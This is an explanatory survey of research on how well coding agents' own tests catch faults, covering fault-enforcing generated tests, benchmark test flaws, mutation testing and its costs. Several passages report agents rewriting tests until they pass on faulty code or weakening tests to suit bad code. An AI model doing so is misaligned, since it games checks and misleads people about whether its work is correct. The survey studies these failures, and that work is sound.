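Charoosaei and colleagues measured how often a model writes such tests. They took 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, the quantum-computing framework Qiskit and the data-analysis library pandas, and planted 60,780 small faults in the code around the changes. They kept only detectable faults that the projects' own tests had missed. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the difference between the two, but not the correct version. The model wrote a test for the changed lines.

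| Class of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fail-to-pass | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| **Number of tests** | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

In 92 of the 145 pull requests, the model wrote at least one test that enforced a planted fault. Many of these tests, like the SciPy one, passed only if an ordinary call raised an error. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, compared with 3–9% of the fail-to-pass tests. An unexpected exception should make a tester suspicious, but the model often recorded it as the intended result. Even among tests that didn't expect an exception, fault-enforcing ones were 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fail-to-pass ones.

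Running these tests on the old code would not have exposed their flaws. In 99.8% of the cases the researchers could compare, the behavior the test enforced did not exist before the pull request. Such a test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, as a good test does.

The rule for accepting tests accounts for part of the result. The model had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed on the faulty code and ran the target lines. A first draft that exposed the fault therefore counted as a failure, and the model had to change it. Fail-to-pass tests appear in the table only because the researchers kept the last attempt when the turns ran out. Nobody knows how many first drafts exposed the fault, or how many of these the model then rewrote into tests that enforced it.

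So the ratio between the two classes reflects this way of generating tests more than the model's ability to spot a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues acknowledge that the rule contributes to the gap and call for a comparison without it. But the rule is common, and the table understates the problem for people who use such generators. Of the tests that passed on the faulty code, which a generator would normally keep, 11% to 29% enforced the fault, depending on the project. A coding agent is in a somewhat better position because it can respond to a failing test by repairing the code instead of the test.

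The faults were also artificial, and many that the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might detect more of them, and it might also be better at following the instruction to make the test pass.

Once a project merges a fault-enforcing test, the test usually keeps enforcing the fault through ordinary development. The researchers carried 2,480 pairs of faults and tests forward through later pull requests, for a median of four to nine months depending on the project. At the end, 83–91% of the tests still passed only on the faulty code. Nearly all the others dropped out because a later change rewrote the faulty lines. The test came to detect the fault in only seven pairs, all in pandas, because nearby changes happened to make the faulty code crash.

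The researchers put the fault back into every later version, so nobody could repair it, and the experiment doesn't show how long such tests last when people are looking for the bug. The projects' own tests would have given developers a reason to look for it in 36.3% of the SciPy cases, but in only 6.1% for Qiskit and 7.6% for pandas. In a deliberately harsh simulation, the researchers also let up to 24 faults accumulate in one code base, and the generated tests still enforced 83–92% of them at the end.

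### When the patch and the test share a mistake

An agent that writes its test first can't copy the expected answer from its code, but it can still misunderstand the task and make the same mistake in both the test and the code. The agent that thought orders of 10 should pay a reduced fee of 3 would have made that mistake whether it wrote the test or the code first.

In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the test-first approach on 455 missing functions from eight Python projects. Their agent wrote tests for a function, then wrote the function, then ran the tests and revised either the tests or the function for up to ten rounds. A function counted as completed if it passed the project's own tests, which the agent never saw. The agent completed 90.8% of the functions with DeepSeek-V3.2, 78.2% with GPT-5-mini and 59.3% with a small Qwen model.

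Most of the functions that failed had passed the agent's own tests. To find out why, the researchers ran those tests on the correct functions. Some of the tests passed on these too, so they were too weak to detect the fault. The other tests failed on the correct functions, which showed that the agent had written the wrong behavior into both its test and its code. All three models produced both kinds of test. The agent may have written some of the weak tests because its instructions were to focus on ordinary usage "rather than obscure edge cases".

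An agent that revises both its tests and its code can also mishandle a disagreement between them, by breaking correct code to satisfy a bad test or by dropping a good test to suit bad code. Yu, Li and colleagues found this in only 3–8% of the failures; usually, the tests agreed with the faulty code.

The tests did improve from round to round, and their mutation scores rose. These scores are more informative than most, because the researchers planted the faults in the *correct* function and gave a zero to any set of tests that failed on the original, correct version. Under that rule, the two tests copied from the shop's buggy code would have scored zero instead of 100%. An agent can't apply the rule to its own tests, because it has no correct function to run them on.

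### What a pass is worth when the agent may have misread the task

The earlier calculation, in which a check with 80% sensitivity raised confidence from 70% to 92%, treated all faults alike. Suppose instead that half of the 300 faulty patches contain a slip, such as a wrong boundary, and that the other half rest on a misreading of the task. The agent's tests catch 80% of the slips, as they might catch mutants, but only 5% of the misreadings:

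*s* = 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425

P(correct | pass) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.425)) ≈ 0.80

A pass now raises confidence from 70% to about 80%. Of the roughly 172 faulty patches that get through, 30 contain slips and about 142 rest on misreadings. The even split and the 5% are assumptions, but we can vary the two rates to see which matters more:

| Slips caught | Misreadings caught | Confidence after a pass |
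|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 80% | 5% | 80% |
| 100% | 5% | 83% |
| 80% | 50% | 87% |

With this mix of faults, an agent that improves its tests until they catch every slip gains three points. Catching half of the misreadings would gain seven, but a mutation score doesn't measure whether the tests can do that.

### Vetted tests miss faults too

A test written by someone else isn't based on the agent's misreading, but it may still fail to check the point the agent misread. SWE-bench Verified is a useful example because people vetted its tests. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), expert engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark, with three engineers reviewing each task, and kept 500.

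*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed these tests, written by 30 leading agents, and then strengthened the tests in two stages. In the first stage, a model reads the issue, the reference fix and the developers' tests, writes additional tests, and loosens any that depend on incidental details of the fix. A program then traces which lines of the same function or class affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run yet.

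In the second stage, a model looks for faults that still get through by writing wrong patches that pass the developers' tests. In one task, from the astronomy library Astropy, a file reader should accept the marker "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The wrong patch accepts only "NO" and "no", the two spellings in the tests. Three models vote on whether each new patch concerns the issue and whether it behaves like the reference fix. If a wrong patch passes the strengthened tests, the system writes a test to reject it. If a patch equivalent to the reference fix fails, the system loosens the test responsible.

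The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or about one in five. They rejected at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%) and lowered the agents' solve rates by an average of 14.56 percentage points. The leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and from first place to fifth. The first batch of additional tests lowered solve rates by an average of 10.34 points. Testing the lines that had not been run increased the drop to 11.30 points, and using deliberately wrong patches increased it to 14.56.

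Some of the rejected patches seem to come from misreading the task. In Django's administration pages, a "Save as new" button creates a new record, so it should appear for users who have permission to add records. The old code required permission to *change* them instead. One agent's patch required both permissions, and it passed because no test covered a user who could add records but not change them. An agent that believes both permissions are necessary would have no reason to write that test either.

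In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the researchers blamed faulty logic for 47 and incomplete fixes for 35. Only seven involved a boundary or an off-by-one error, the mistakes that standard mutants imitate best. The developers' tests had probably already caught many of these mistakes, so such mistakes may be more common among faulty patches in general.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, strengthened the same benchmark with a system called STING. It alters the reference fix, both with standard mutation operators and by asking a model for changes. In 77% of the tasks, at least one altered fix passed every existing test. Nearly all of these came from the model, since the standard operators produced survivors in only 50 tasks. A model then writes tests to distinguish each survivor from the reference fix, and STING keeps a test only if it meets three conditions:

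1. It passes on the reference fix.
2. It fails on at least one altered fix that the old tests let through.
3. It still passes after rewrites of the reference fix that preserve its behavior, and a model does not judge it to be tied to the implementation.

The rewrites include renaming variables, swapping the two sides of a comparison and turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. The third condition removed 23% of the candidates and left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. One fault these tests caught closely resembles the shop's forgotten banner. A Django fix changed the format of one function's text output, so a second function that read this output had to change too. An agent had updated only the first function, which was also the only one the developers' test checked.

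STING's tests lowered the solve rates of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points. For agents in both studies, the drop was about half as large as with SWE-ABS. Atlassian's Rovo Dev, for example, lost 8.0 points with STING and 15.6 with SWE-ABS. STING used a smaller model and filtered its tests more strictly, so it may have missed real faults. SWE-ABS may also have rejected some correct patches. Li and colleagues inspected 66 of the patches that STING rejected and found at most one doubtful case.

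### Tests that reject correct work

A test that depends on a choice the task left open can reject a correct patch. Suppose the shop's reference fix stores the limit in a constant called `FREE_FROM`, and a test imports that constant. A patch that writes `>= 10` directly is correct but fails the test.

Yu, Cao and colleagues found tests of this kind in 53 of the 500 tasks when they read through their results, even though the system had tried to loosen them. One issue reported that pytest crashed when it displayed a value made of raw bytes. The reference fix shortens the displayed value to 42 characters, a length that doesn't appear in the issue, and a new test required the output to be no longer than that. The researchers corrected such tests by hand before computing the figures above. Excluding those 53 tasks lowers the number of strengthened tasks from 251 to 206 and the average drop from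 14.56 points to 11.22.

STING's rewrites would not have caught this test, because a rewrite that preserves the code's behavior also preserves the limit of 42. The rewrites can reveal that a test depends on how the code is written, but a test that requires an arbitrary part of the code's behavior will pass on every rewrite, so only the model's or a person's judgment can catch it.

Developers write overly strict tests too. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it described the original benchmark's tests as "often overly specific", and the new version was vetted in a process meant to exclude such cases. OpenAI later had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the implementation. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that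 checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation` that the task never mentions, so they crash on any solution without a function of that name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task did not describe. One task describes a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests cover all three bugs that the original pull request fixed.

These were the benchmark's hardest tasks, so the rate among the rest is presumably lower. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

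OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI explains that the strict tests come from pull requests, where developers write tests to validate one particular change and don't need to allow for other solutions.

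Making a test too strict doesn't lower its mutation score and may even raise it. For example, a test that compares an error message word for word kills every mutant that alters the wording. About a fifth of the mutants that Goel and colleagues listed altered text, so an agent could raise its score noticeably by copying messages into assertions.

False alarms reduce the reliability of a check's failures more than that of its passes. If a check rejects 80% of the 300 faulty patches in the earlier example and 10% of the 700 correct ones, it passes 630 correct patches and 60 faulty ones. A patch that passes is 91% likely to be correct, only slightly less than without false alarms. But the check rejects 70 correct patches along with 240 faulty ones. Nearly a quarter of its failures are false alarms, and an agent that trusts them will start changing correct code.

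### Where else the expected answer can come from

Charoosaei and colleagues recommend taking expected results from the specification or the pull request description. They also suggest that test generators report a failing test as a possible fault in the code instead of rewriting or discarding it. They cite *On the Risk of Coding Before Testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), which found that writing tests from faulty code lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14% on small functions.

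In the shop, the rule that orders of 10 or more ship free determines what `fee(10)` should be. Many specifications are vaguer, like the requirements that weakened the tests in Qi and colleagues' study. Even a clear specification can be misread. The Django issue asked for the permission to add records, but the agent still required both permissions.

A separate test writer, working from the task alone, may catch a misreading that the first agent can't see. To do so, it must read the task differently and test the point where the two readings differ. If that happened half the time instead of 5% of the time, confidence after a pass would rise from 80% to 87%, as in the last row of the table. Two copies of the same model may well misread the same ambiguous sentence, so a different model is probably a better choice. The second agent will also misread some tasks that the first one understood, and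 the tests it bases on those misreadings will raise false alarms. When the two disagree, someone has to reread the task and decide which is wrong.

The most direct remedy for tests that are too strict is to run them on several correct solutions, since a test that rejects any of them is faulty. Suppose a test requires some arbitrary detail of the reference fix, and three in ten correct solutions differ in that detail. Running the test on five independent correct solutions would then have a 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, chance of exposing the fault.

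But the solutions have to behave differently from one another. SWE-ABS loosens its tests using patches that models classify as equivalent to the reference fix, and those classifications matched a person's in 98 of 100 cases. However, one of its example patches, for the plotting library Matplotlib, differs from the reference fix only by omitting a comment, so no reasonable test could pass one and fail the other. Patches by different agents would vary more, but someone has to confirm that they are correct without relying on the tests being checked. If all the agents misread the task in the same way, their patches will all pass a test that enforces the misreading.

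## Do agents do better work when their tests can catch faults?

A more sensitive test gives users more reason to trust a patch that passes, but it improves the work only if a person, a program or the agent acts on the result. A person or program can reject finished patches that fail. The agent can revise its code when the test fails and stop when it passes. A test that suits one of these purposes may not suit another. In the shop example, testing that `fee(10)` is 0 is a good way to reject patches that still have the original bug, but an agent that stops as soon as that test passes will never repair the banner.

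### Throwing out finished patches

In 2024, Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both a fix and tests for each issue. They kept a fix only if it passed all the agent's tests, including one that had failed on the old code. Of the fixes they kept, 47.8% were correct, more than double the agent's usual rate, but the filter kept only 20% of the correct fixes. If this experiment covered the same 276 tasks as their others, of which SWE-agent solved 50, then about 21 fixes passed, 10 of them correct, and the filter rejected about 95% of the faulty fixes.

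Later filters discarded fewer of the correct patches. An earlier version of Ahmed and colleagues' test generator wrote five tests per issue and discarded a patch only if it failed all five. On patches from 22 leading systems, it kept 30–41% of the correct patches, and 65–92% of the patches it kept were correct. Their 2025 version kept 47.9–72.8% of the correct patches and still raised the share of correct patches among those it kept.

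For current models, the best evidence comes from a much larger collection. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, gathered 82,579 patches by coding agents for 619 tasks, about a third of them correct, and ran newly generated tests on all of them. They had left out issues that most agents could easily reproduce. The last column below applies the earlier formula for how much a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct:

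| Author of the tests | Faulty patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Effect of a pass on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | × 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | × 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | × 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | × 3.0 |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests caught the most faulty patches, but they accepted only half of the correct ones. With 700 correct and 300 faulty patches, as in the earlier example, they would raise the share of correct patches from 70% to about 91% but reject 349 correct patches. Claude Opus 5's tests would raise the share about as much and reject 233. A system that generates 20 patches per issue can tolerate these rejections. If a system generates only one patch, a failed test is a better reason to re-examine the patch than to discard it.

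Some of these rejections are debatable. One task concerns a setting in Caddy, a web server, that lists the network addresses to use. GPT-5.6-sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the developers' tests check. It also required an error for an empty setting, although the developers' tests don't check for one. The issue mentions neither point. GPT-5.6-sol's test was fail-to-pass, yet it rejected only 66.2% of the faulty patches for this task and accepted only 49.1% of the correct ones.

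Patches that pass generated tests can still be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of evidence from several benchmarks, cites two counts from a set of 449 tasks. In one, 50 of 229 patches that passed generated tests failed hidden tests, and in the other, 58 of 176 did.

Tests can also help choose among several patches. According to *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026), a system is twice as likely to pick a plausible fix if it considers only patches that came with a candidate test for the bug. But an agent that can write such a test has probably understood the bug, so the test may be a sign of a good patch without having improved it.

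### Writing more tests

Chen and colleagues, who had counted the print statements in agents' test files, also changed how many test files agents wrote to see whether this affected their patches. They told two models that wrote relatively few test files to write at least one per task, and two that nearly always wrote them to write none. Each model repeated the same 500 tasks under the new instructions, which gave 2,000 pairs of runs to compare.

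| Model | New instruction | Tasks solved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, but the amount of text used changed substantially for three of the four models. Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as much text without its test files.

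The tests may still have been useful. The 95% interval for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so a real loss is possible. Among the tasks where Kimi and DeepSeek actually stopped writing test files, they solved 59 that they had failed before and failed 91 that they had solved before. Picking out those tasks afterward makes the comparison less reliable, and each model had only one run per task and instruction. Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's own tests or short commands.

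More importantly, the instructions changed the number of test files, not their ability to detect faults. There is little reason to expect a better patch from an extra file that mostly prints values or checks what the agent already believed.

### Giving the agent a test to satisfy

The agent mini-SWE-agent normally starts by writing its own test for the bug. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced that test with tests from three specialized generators and left the rest of the agent alone. On 100 tasks with GPT-5.4, the original agent solved 74, and the three altered versions solved 71, 71 and 73.

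| Test generator | Fail-to-pass tests | Change in tasks solved | Tests that also failed on the reference fix | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-Otter++ | 50 | −1 | 50 | −2 |
| Issue2Test | 42 | 0 | 58 | −3 |
| AssertFlip | 70 | +2 | 30 | −3 |

Any of these differences could be due to chance, but in total there was a net gain of one task with the fail-to-pass tests and a loss of eight with the tests that rejected correct code. The original agent also had a test, which it wrote itself, so the small gain doesn't mean that a good test is no better than none.

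Among the tasks that only the original agent had solved, Guo and colleagues found several where a fail-to-pass test covered just part of the issue. In one, Django's administration pages displayed Chinese characters in one kind of field as escape codes. The same fault affected an editable form and a read-only page, but the test checked only the form. The agent repaired the form, saw the test pass and submitted its patch.

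SWE-Doctor writes a separate test for each requirement in the issue. It then runs the tests in a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its values, and gives the repair agent a report on the likely cause. On 50 tasks from the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, SWE-Doctor solved 56% with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 48% without the debugging step and 44% for mini-SWE-agent.

The debugging helped only where the tests were wrong. On tasks with fail-to-pass tests, the agent solved 60.0% with or without debugging. On tasks whose tests failed even on the reference fix, debugging raised the rate from 40.6% to 53.1%, probably four more tasks. So a test with a wrong expectation can still help an agent find the fault, provided the agent studies what the program does rather than just trying to make the test pass.

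### Stopping at the first pass

An agent that stops when its test passes needs a test that rejects plausible but wrong fixes. In an experiment for *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, an agent running GPT-5-mini wrote a test and a fix together. It left 166 tasks unsolved, and in 80 of them its test was fail-to-pass. In those 80 tasks, the agent reproduced the bug, wrote a wrong fix, saw the test pass and stopped.

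The same paper separates strict fail-to-pass tests from lax ones. For each generated test, a model altered the reference fix to produce plausible wrong fixes, for instance one that hides the symptom or handles only the input in the bug report. The researchers called a test lax if about 20% or more of these altered fixes passed it but failed the developers' test. They then gave the tests to a repair agent and compared its results with its results on the same tasks without them:

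| Kind of test | Cases | Solved without the test | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict fail-to-pass | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax fail-to-pass | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Rejects the reference fix | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

This is fairly direct evidence that sensitivity matters, since both kinds of fail-to-pass test reproduce the bug but only the strict kind helped. However, the researchers sorted the tests after the fact, so the strict ones may simply belong to issues with clearer descriptions. They also used the developers' tests both to identify which generated tests were strict and to judge whether the agent had solved the task, so a strict test may help partly by revealing what the final grading will check.

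CoHarden tries to make tests stricter during the work. The agent writes a test before any fix, then produces a fix. In each round, a model writes up to 12 wrong variations of that fix, and the agent strengthens its test against any that the test misses. The loop ends when the revised test is no longer much laxer than the one before it. With GPT-5-mini, CoHarden solved 69.4% of 433 tasks. Without the strengthening rounds, it solved 61.0%, even though more of its tests were fail-to-pass (82.6% instead of 78.9%). With extra rounds of ordinary self-revision instead, it solved 63.8%, so additional computation explains only part of the gain. However, the agent revises the fix along with the test, so the gain can't be credited to the stricter tests alone.

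### One repair agent and several sources of tests

Tao and colleagues kept the repair agent the same and changed only who wrote the test. In their system ExecCritic, the test-writing agent works from the issue and the old code and never sees a patch. Once it has a test that fails cleanly on the old code, the repair proceeds as follows:

1. The repair agent writes a first patch without any test from the system.
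2. The system runs the test on the patch. If the test passes, the system submits the patch immediately.
3. If the test fails, the repair agent sees the output but not the test's code. It can revise the patch or submit it anyway.
4. After five unsuccessful revisions, the system submits the latest patch.

The repair agent can't edit the test, so it can't make the test pass by weakening it. If the test writer never produces a clean failure, the first patch stands. These are the shares of tasks solved, averaged over three repair runs, before any special training:

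| Source of the test | Qwen3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 57.3% | | |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3% | 85.7% | 62.3% |
| The benchmark | 69.4% | 89.7% | 73.4% |

The small Qwen model did worse with its own tests than with none, and better with tests from GPT-5.6-sol. Every generated test that reached the repair agent had failed cleanly on the old code, so an initial failure was not enough to make a test useful. GPT-5.6-sol's tests were far more likely than Qwen's to pass on the reference fix.

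The procedure also narrows down how Qwen's tests made its results worse. If a weak test passes on a faulty first patch, the system submits that patch, as it would have without a test. The result can get worse only when a test rejects a correct patch and the agent then breaks it, so these false alarms caused the 3.9-point loss. The number of broken patches must have been larger than the loss suggests, because any successful repairs offset some of them.

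On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's own tests added 0.7 points, while the benchmark's tests added 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests cover too little because each set targets one behavior. The median Pro task has three fail-to-pass tests from the developers, compared with one in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests may also have an unfair advantage. OpenAI's audit found that some Pro tests require details the task doesn't specify, and an agent that sees those tests fail can learn the details from the output.

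### When does a failed test do more good than harm?

A little arithmetic helps to reconcile these results. Let *c* be the share of first patches that are correct, and let *s* and *a* be the test's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Let *f* be the chance that the agent turns a rejected faulty patch into a correct one, and *b* the chance that it breaks a rejected correct one. Then, in a procedure like ExecCritic's:

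change in share solved = (1 − *c*) × *s* × *f* − *c* × *a* × *b*

In this formula, more test files help only if they raise *s*, which fits the results of the instructions to write more or fewer tests. A test that covers half the issue has a modest *s*, so it brings a modest gain. The benchmark's tests have an *a* of zero because they define what counts as correct, but even with excellent tests, an agent must still find the right fix. With the benchmark's tests, Qwen gained 8.2 of the 38.8 points available, so it repaired only about a fifth of its faulty first patches. GPT-5.6 repaired about 44% of its own on SWE-bench Verified.

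False alarms do more harm as agents improve, because there are more correct patches to break. If *f* and *b* are equal, feedback helps only when *s* / *a* is greater than *c* / (1 − *c*). An agent whose first patch is right 61.2% of the time, as Qwen's is, needs tests that reject faulty patches more than about 1.6 times as often as correct ones. At 81.5% the ratio must be more than about 4.4, and at 90% it must be more than 9. An agent that can recognize false alarms has a lower *b*, so it can benefit from less accurate tests.

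The formula may also explain the small gain on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.6 starts at 61.6% there, so its tests must reject faulty patches about 1.6 times as often as correct ones to break even. Lu and colleagues, who drew more than half their tasks from Pro, measured a ratio of about 1.8 for GPT-5.6-sol's tests. That is close to break-even, although the two experiments generated their tests differently.

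Old tests can also help because they raise few false alarms, since they usually describe behavior that the developers still want. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) picked out a few existing tests related to each issue and used them in three repair systems, which then solved 8.0–12.9% more issues. These tests can't detect the reported bug, but they can catch a patch that breaks something else.

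### An experiment that varies only sensitivity

None of these studies varies only the tests' sensitivity. ExecCritic comes close, but tests from GPT-5.6-sol and Qwen also differ in false alarms, coverage of the issue and clarity of error messages.

A direct experiment could start with a strong test for each task and make weaker versions by loosening or deleting assertions. Every version would have to fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix and several different correct patches. The versions would differ mainly in the share of plausible wrong patches they reject, say 20%, 50% or 80%. The researchers would assign the versions at random, give the repair agent the same budget each time, and show it only whether the test passed, since a stronger test may also print a more helpful message. They would grade the final patches with separate tests that had not been used to write or select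 the versions.

The effect could be small enough to miss. Suppose an agent's first patch is right 61.2% of the time and it repairs a quarter of the faulty patches that a test rejects. Raising the test's sensitivity from 50% to 80% would then add about 2.9 points to the share of runs that end with a correct patch. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would take about 4,000 runs per version, while the SWE-Doctor comparison used 100 tasks. Fewer than 400 runs per version would be enough if every run started from a saved faulty first patch, because the share repaired would then rise from 12.5% to 20%.

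## What does it cost to measure, and how is the cost cut?

For a bug fix, running the new test on the old code and then on the new code takes two runs, and the agent has usually already done the second. Measuring coverage takes one run with the coverage tool on, or two if the lines the fix removed also count. Mutation testing takes one run per mutant, so larger patches need more runs.

Suppose an agent changes 40 lines, a tool makes three mutants of each, and the project's tests take 20 seconds. Running all the tests on all 120 mutants takes 40 minutes. But most tests never run the mutated line. If the few that do take 2 seconds per mutant, running only those cuts the total to 4 minutes. Also limiting the run to 30 randomly chosen mutants cuts it to 1 minute.

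| Measure | Runs | Time in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail before, pass after | 2 | 40 seconds |
| Coverage of the changed lines | 1 or 2 | 20–40 seconds, plus the tool's overhead |
| Mutation testing with all tests | 120 | 40 minutes |
| Mutation testing with only the tests that reach each mutant | 120 | 4 minutes |
| The same, with a sample of 30 mutants | 30 | 1 minute |

Mutation testing's control run on the unaltered code can also record which tests reach which lines.

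Many real patches are smaller than this. Goel and colleagues listed about 14 mutants per patch, which would take under five minutes to test at 20 seconds each. Whole programs can take much longer. *Mutation testing for the agentic era*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives an example with 1,000 mutants and a five-minute test suite, which would take 83 hours. The company released two mutation testing tools for agents, MuTON and mewt, in 2026.

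Small amounts of machine time also add up when a model is in training. If the model makes 128 attempts at its tasks between updates, one minute of mutation testing per attempt adds about 2.1 machine-hours per update, and 40 minutes per attempt adds about 85. Spreading the attempts across 128 machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total machine time.

### Trying fewer mutants

Sampling mutants makes the score less precise. If 70% of 30 sampled mutants are killed, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30), or about 8 percentage points, so the true score could easily be 60% or 80%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many mutants.

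That formula assumes that each mutant adds independent information, but mutants of the same line usually don't. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues at Google generated every mutant their tool could make for the lines involved in 1,502 bug fixes. On more than 90% of the lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none. Thirty mutants from ten lines may therefore provide little more information than ten mutants would, so it is better to take one from each of 30 lines. Testing one mutant per line can still miss a gap in the tests. In the shop example, a test that `fee(20)` is 0 kills a mutant that makes the condition always false, but not the one that changes `>= 10` to `> 10` on the same line.

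Sampling does less harm when the aim is to write better tests. Petrović and colleagues cite 1980 dissertations by Acree and Budd, which found that tests written to kill a random 10% of mutants were almost as effective as tests that killed them all. In the example, 10% is only 12 mutants, far too few for a precise score but enough to expose several gaps. The sample size can also be set in ways other than a fixed percentage. *Evaluating Random Mutant Selection at Class-Level in Projects with Non-Adequate Test Suites* (2016) describes a method that keeps drawing mutants until the sample is statistically large enough. *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) starts from the time available, using the example of a hypothetical team that runs its mutants each weekend.

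Mutating only the changed lines saves the most work in a large project. But it doesn't measure how well the tests check the rest of the program, which the change may also have broken. If the shop's invoices rely on `fee`, the tests may kill every mutant of `fee` even though none of them checks the invoices.

Mutants on lines that no test reaches are certain to survive, so they can be skipped, but they still count in the score. Suppose 30 of the 120 mutants are on such lines and the tests kill 63 of the other 90. The patch's score is 52.5%, and leaving out the skipped mutants would inflate it to 70%.

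Trail of Bits' tools extend this idea by trying the crudest faults first. If the tests still pass after a line is removed, the tools skip subtler changes to that line. This saves the most work on the most poorly tested code. But poorly tested lines then contribute fewer mutants, so the score isn't comparable with an ordinary mutation score.

A slower method of generating mutants can take less time per useful fault if more of its mutants are useful. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) compares the rule-based tool mutmut with models that see the existing tests and try to write a fault that passes them. A fault counted as useful if it passed those tests but failed a larger reference set, which confirmed that it was a real fault. On two collections of short Python exercises, mutmut took 2.4 seconds per mutant, but only 4–6% were useful, which works out to 42–54 seconds per useful fault.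 GPT-5.1 Codex Mini took 16–30 seconds per attempt and 23–37 seconds per useful fault. This comparison leaves out the price of the tokens. The model's mutants also can't give a fair mutation score, because the model wrote them to pass the existing tests.

### Running fewer tests on each mutant

Once one test has killed a mutant, the remaining tests can't change the score, so the tool can skip them. But stopping early doesn't show whether other tests would have caught the same fault. It would have spoiled Goel and colleagues' comparison, because they needed to know which mutants the old tests, the agents' tests and the task tests each killed.

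An agent that adds tests in several rounds can also skip the mutants that earlier tests killed. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 20 tests for each of a set of small functions, and found that about the first five accounted for over 85% of the final mutation score. Suppose the full set kills 80 of 100 mutants and the first five tests kill 68. Those five tests take at most 500 runs, and the other 15 take at most 480 because only 32 mutants remain, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to at most 980. The earlier results stay valid only while the code and the earlier tests stay the same. If the agent loosens an old assertion, mutants that the assertion used to kill may survive.

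Trail of Bits recommends running a few fast, relevant tests first, then running the full suite only on the mutants that survive. This gives the same score as running the full suite on every mutant, provided the fast tests belong to the suite.

### Predicting the result without running anything

A model can also read the code and a test and predict whether the test would kill a mutant. According to *WITNESS* (2025), early predictors did this for a whole test suite, while later ones use deep learning to predict the result for each pair of test and mutant. The paper argues that the later ones require so much setup and maintenance that they partly defeat their purpose.

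Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM-RF*, trained models to predict whether a new test runs correctly, whether it increases coverage, and whether it raises the mutation score. They report accuracy as F1, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect predictor scores 1. Their best model averaged 0.69 across the three predictions and 0.63 on the mutation prediction, up from 0.56 before training. On a separate set of projects, with tests written by other models, its F1 for the mutation prediction ranged from 0.58 for Go to 0.71 for Java.

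A bigger and somewhat less accurate model processed all the samples in under three hours, whereas building the projects and running the tests took several days. Bruches and colleagues also report that the predictions match real runs well on average, but some of that agreement comes from errors that cancel. The predicted share of useful tests for GPT-5 was 33%, close to the real 36%. For Go, however, the predicted share was 41% and the real share 67%, while for Java they were 27% and 7%.

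The model's predictions may be good enough for discarding the least promising of many candidate tests before running the rest, but they are weak evidence about any single test. They also don't identify a surviving mutant for an agent to work on, since the model predicts only whether the score will rise.

### Costs that faster machines don't remove

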